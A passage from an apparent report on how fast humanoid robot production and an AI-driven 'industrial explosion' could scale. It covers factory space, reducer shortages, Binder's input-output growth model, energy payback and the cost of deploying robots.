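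Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 staff. It based the floor space on Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory, assuming the factory would reach 60% of its target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Agility's factory currently makes at most 500 robots a year, and at that rate the same output would take 12 times the space. But car factories achieve about the output per square foot that Epoch AI assumes, so the estimate is reasonable for a mature product.

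**Parts.** The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about three million reducers of the planetary type a year, and Epoch AI's reference design uses six, which limits production to

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers set the same limit. Even that limit assumes every reducer goes into a humanoid, although other machines need them too. Doubling the output of both types would raise the limit to a million humanoids, at which point a third type, strain wave gears, would become scarce. At 1.25 million, torque sensors and precise joint encoders would also run short. Cameras and batteries would not limit production.

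Epoch AI expects suppliers to make four times as many reducers by 2030 under present plans, and thinks 10 to 30 times as many is plausible after a demand shock. Complex hands would make the shortage worse. If most makers copied Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, each robot could need three times as many reducers. Simple grippers would let factories build many more robots, but those robots might not be able to do the work that created the demand.

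### Robots that build robots

Epoch AI mostly left out the possibility that robots will help build factories and more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Davidson and Hadshar argue that such robots could make physical output grow explosively. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since used US government statistics to estimate how fast that growth could be, and discussed the results on Forethought's podcast.

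Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. He argues that such a system could also control robots, because people have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the 1940s. He also argues that machine labour would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. Once machines do all the work, he argues, growth depends on how fast factories, mines and power stations can produce more of themselves.

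*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculates this last step from tables of what about 400 American industries buy from one another. Let x be the list of every industry's output. If nobody consumes anything and all industries grow at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where A gives the materials and parts that each unit of output uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings needed to produce it. With only one industry, this becomes

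g = (1 − a − d) / k

Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and takes 67 cents' worth of equipment to produce. Then g is about 0.6 a year, and output doubles in ln 2 / 0.6 years, or a little under 14 months. Binder's full calculation gives 14 months if plants run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. If people consume half of the output, he puts the doubling time at about 20 months.

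Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to start at that speed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production would first double in about four years, then double again in about two. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. These years start from the day AI can completely replace human labour, so the model gives no calendar date.

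**Materials.** Ores get poorer as miners use up the best deposits. The average copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would slow growth very little, because mining is only about 1% of output and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of it. Without fossil fuels, he expects output to take closer to two years than one to double.

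**Energy.** A solar panel must run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make, which *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calls its energy payback time. If that time is T and a share f of all energy goes into making new panels, energy output doubles in

T ln 2 / f

With an energy payback time of one year, panel capacity doubles in about eight months if all the energy goes into making more panels, but in 2.8 years if a quarter does. The rest of the economy needs energy too, so the fraction that goes into panels, f, will be well below 1.

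**Physical testing.** Binder assumes that the research needed for AI and robots to replace workers is already finished. Some of that research requires physical tests that even clever engineers can't speed up. Understanding AI describes a fault in Agility's robots that appeared only after thousands of steps, when a circuit board in the leg had flexed enough to disconnect a cable. A part that fails after 1,000 hours of use takes six weeks to fail even if the robot never stops. In that time, a factory making 10 million robots a year would build more than a million with the same part. Testing a hundred robots at once helps find rare faults, but the part still takes six weeks to wear out in each one.

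Binder's general reply to such bottlenecks is that people freed from other work could do whatever machines can't. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This argument holds on average, but if the remaining tasks are as scattered as Lee expects, machines will often stand idle until the right technician arrives.

The calculation makes a good case that materials and factories would not stop fast growth for long once machines could do everything. It gives no evidence about when machines will reach that point, and records from factories and homes suggest that robots are still far from it.

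### Adding computers to existing machines

Automating heavy machinery can avoid much of the production problem because contractors already own the excavators, whereas a new humanoid's whole body has to be built. A retrofit kit needs none of the scarce robot reducers, because the machine's own hydraulics do the lifting. If each installation takes one day, as Bedrock advertises, 40 crews could fit 10,000 kits in 250 working days.

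Retrofits add working hours to existing machines. An excavator that goes from one eight-hour shift to 20 hours a day gains 12 working hours, so 10,000 such retrofits would add as much digging time as 15,000 new machines working a single shift. This gain is possible only where night work is allowed and there are enough trucks to carry the soil away.

The one-day figure is unproven at scale, and machines that need new valves or a retrained controller would take longer. Retrofitting is probably the faster route for earthmoving and hauling, but a retrofitted excavator can still only dig. Wiring and plumbing can't be automated this way because no machine does that work today.

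### The cost of putting a robot to work

Understanding AI reports that a robot's price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the owner also pays for installation, training, safety equipment and repairs. The table shows how long Binder's $30,000 robot would take to pay for itself if it replaced labour at $30 an hour, first counting only the robot's price and then counting a total cost of $75,000, of which the price would be 40%. The 40% work rate was measured at ZhaoFeng's factory.

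| Use of the robot | Time to earn $30,000 | Time to earn $75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day at human speed | 6 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 20 hours a day at 40% of human speed | 4 months | 10 months |
| 4 hours a day at 40% of human speed | 21 months | Over 4 years |

In the last case the robot may well wear out before it has paid for itself.

Set-up is much faster when a factory repeats the same job. AgiBot's first workstation at one factory took about four months to go live, and later copies took one to two weeks each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). At those rates, a team setting up one workstation at a time would need about nine months for 15 identical workstations, but nearly five years for 15 different ones. Smaller changes also take time. A Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse needs five minutes of training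 for each new product.

Installation could limit growth as much as manufacturing does. If a team needs one to two weeks to install each robot, installing 10 million a year would require 200,000 to 400,000 teams, more than the number of workers Epoch AI expects in the factories. Maintenance would require far fewer people if the robots were reliable. At two hours of repairs per robot each month, a million robots would require about 12,000 full-time technicians.

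Robot makers are trying to reduce this work. According to 经济日报, UBTech says that one person can unpack and set up its new Walker S3 without writing code, that repairs take 76% less time, and that the robot adapts to new tasks over 50% more efficiently. A 50% gain in efficiency would cut the time needed to teach Renault's robot an industrial operation from six months to about four.
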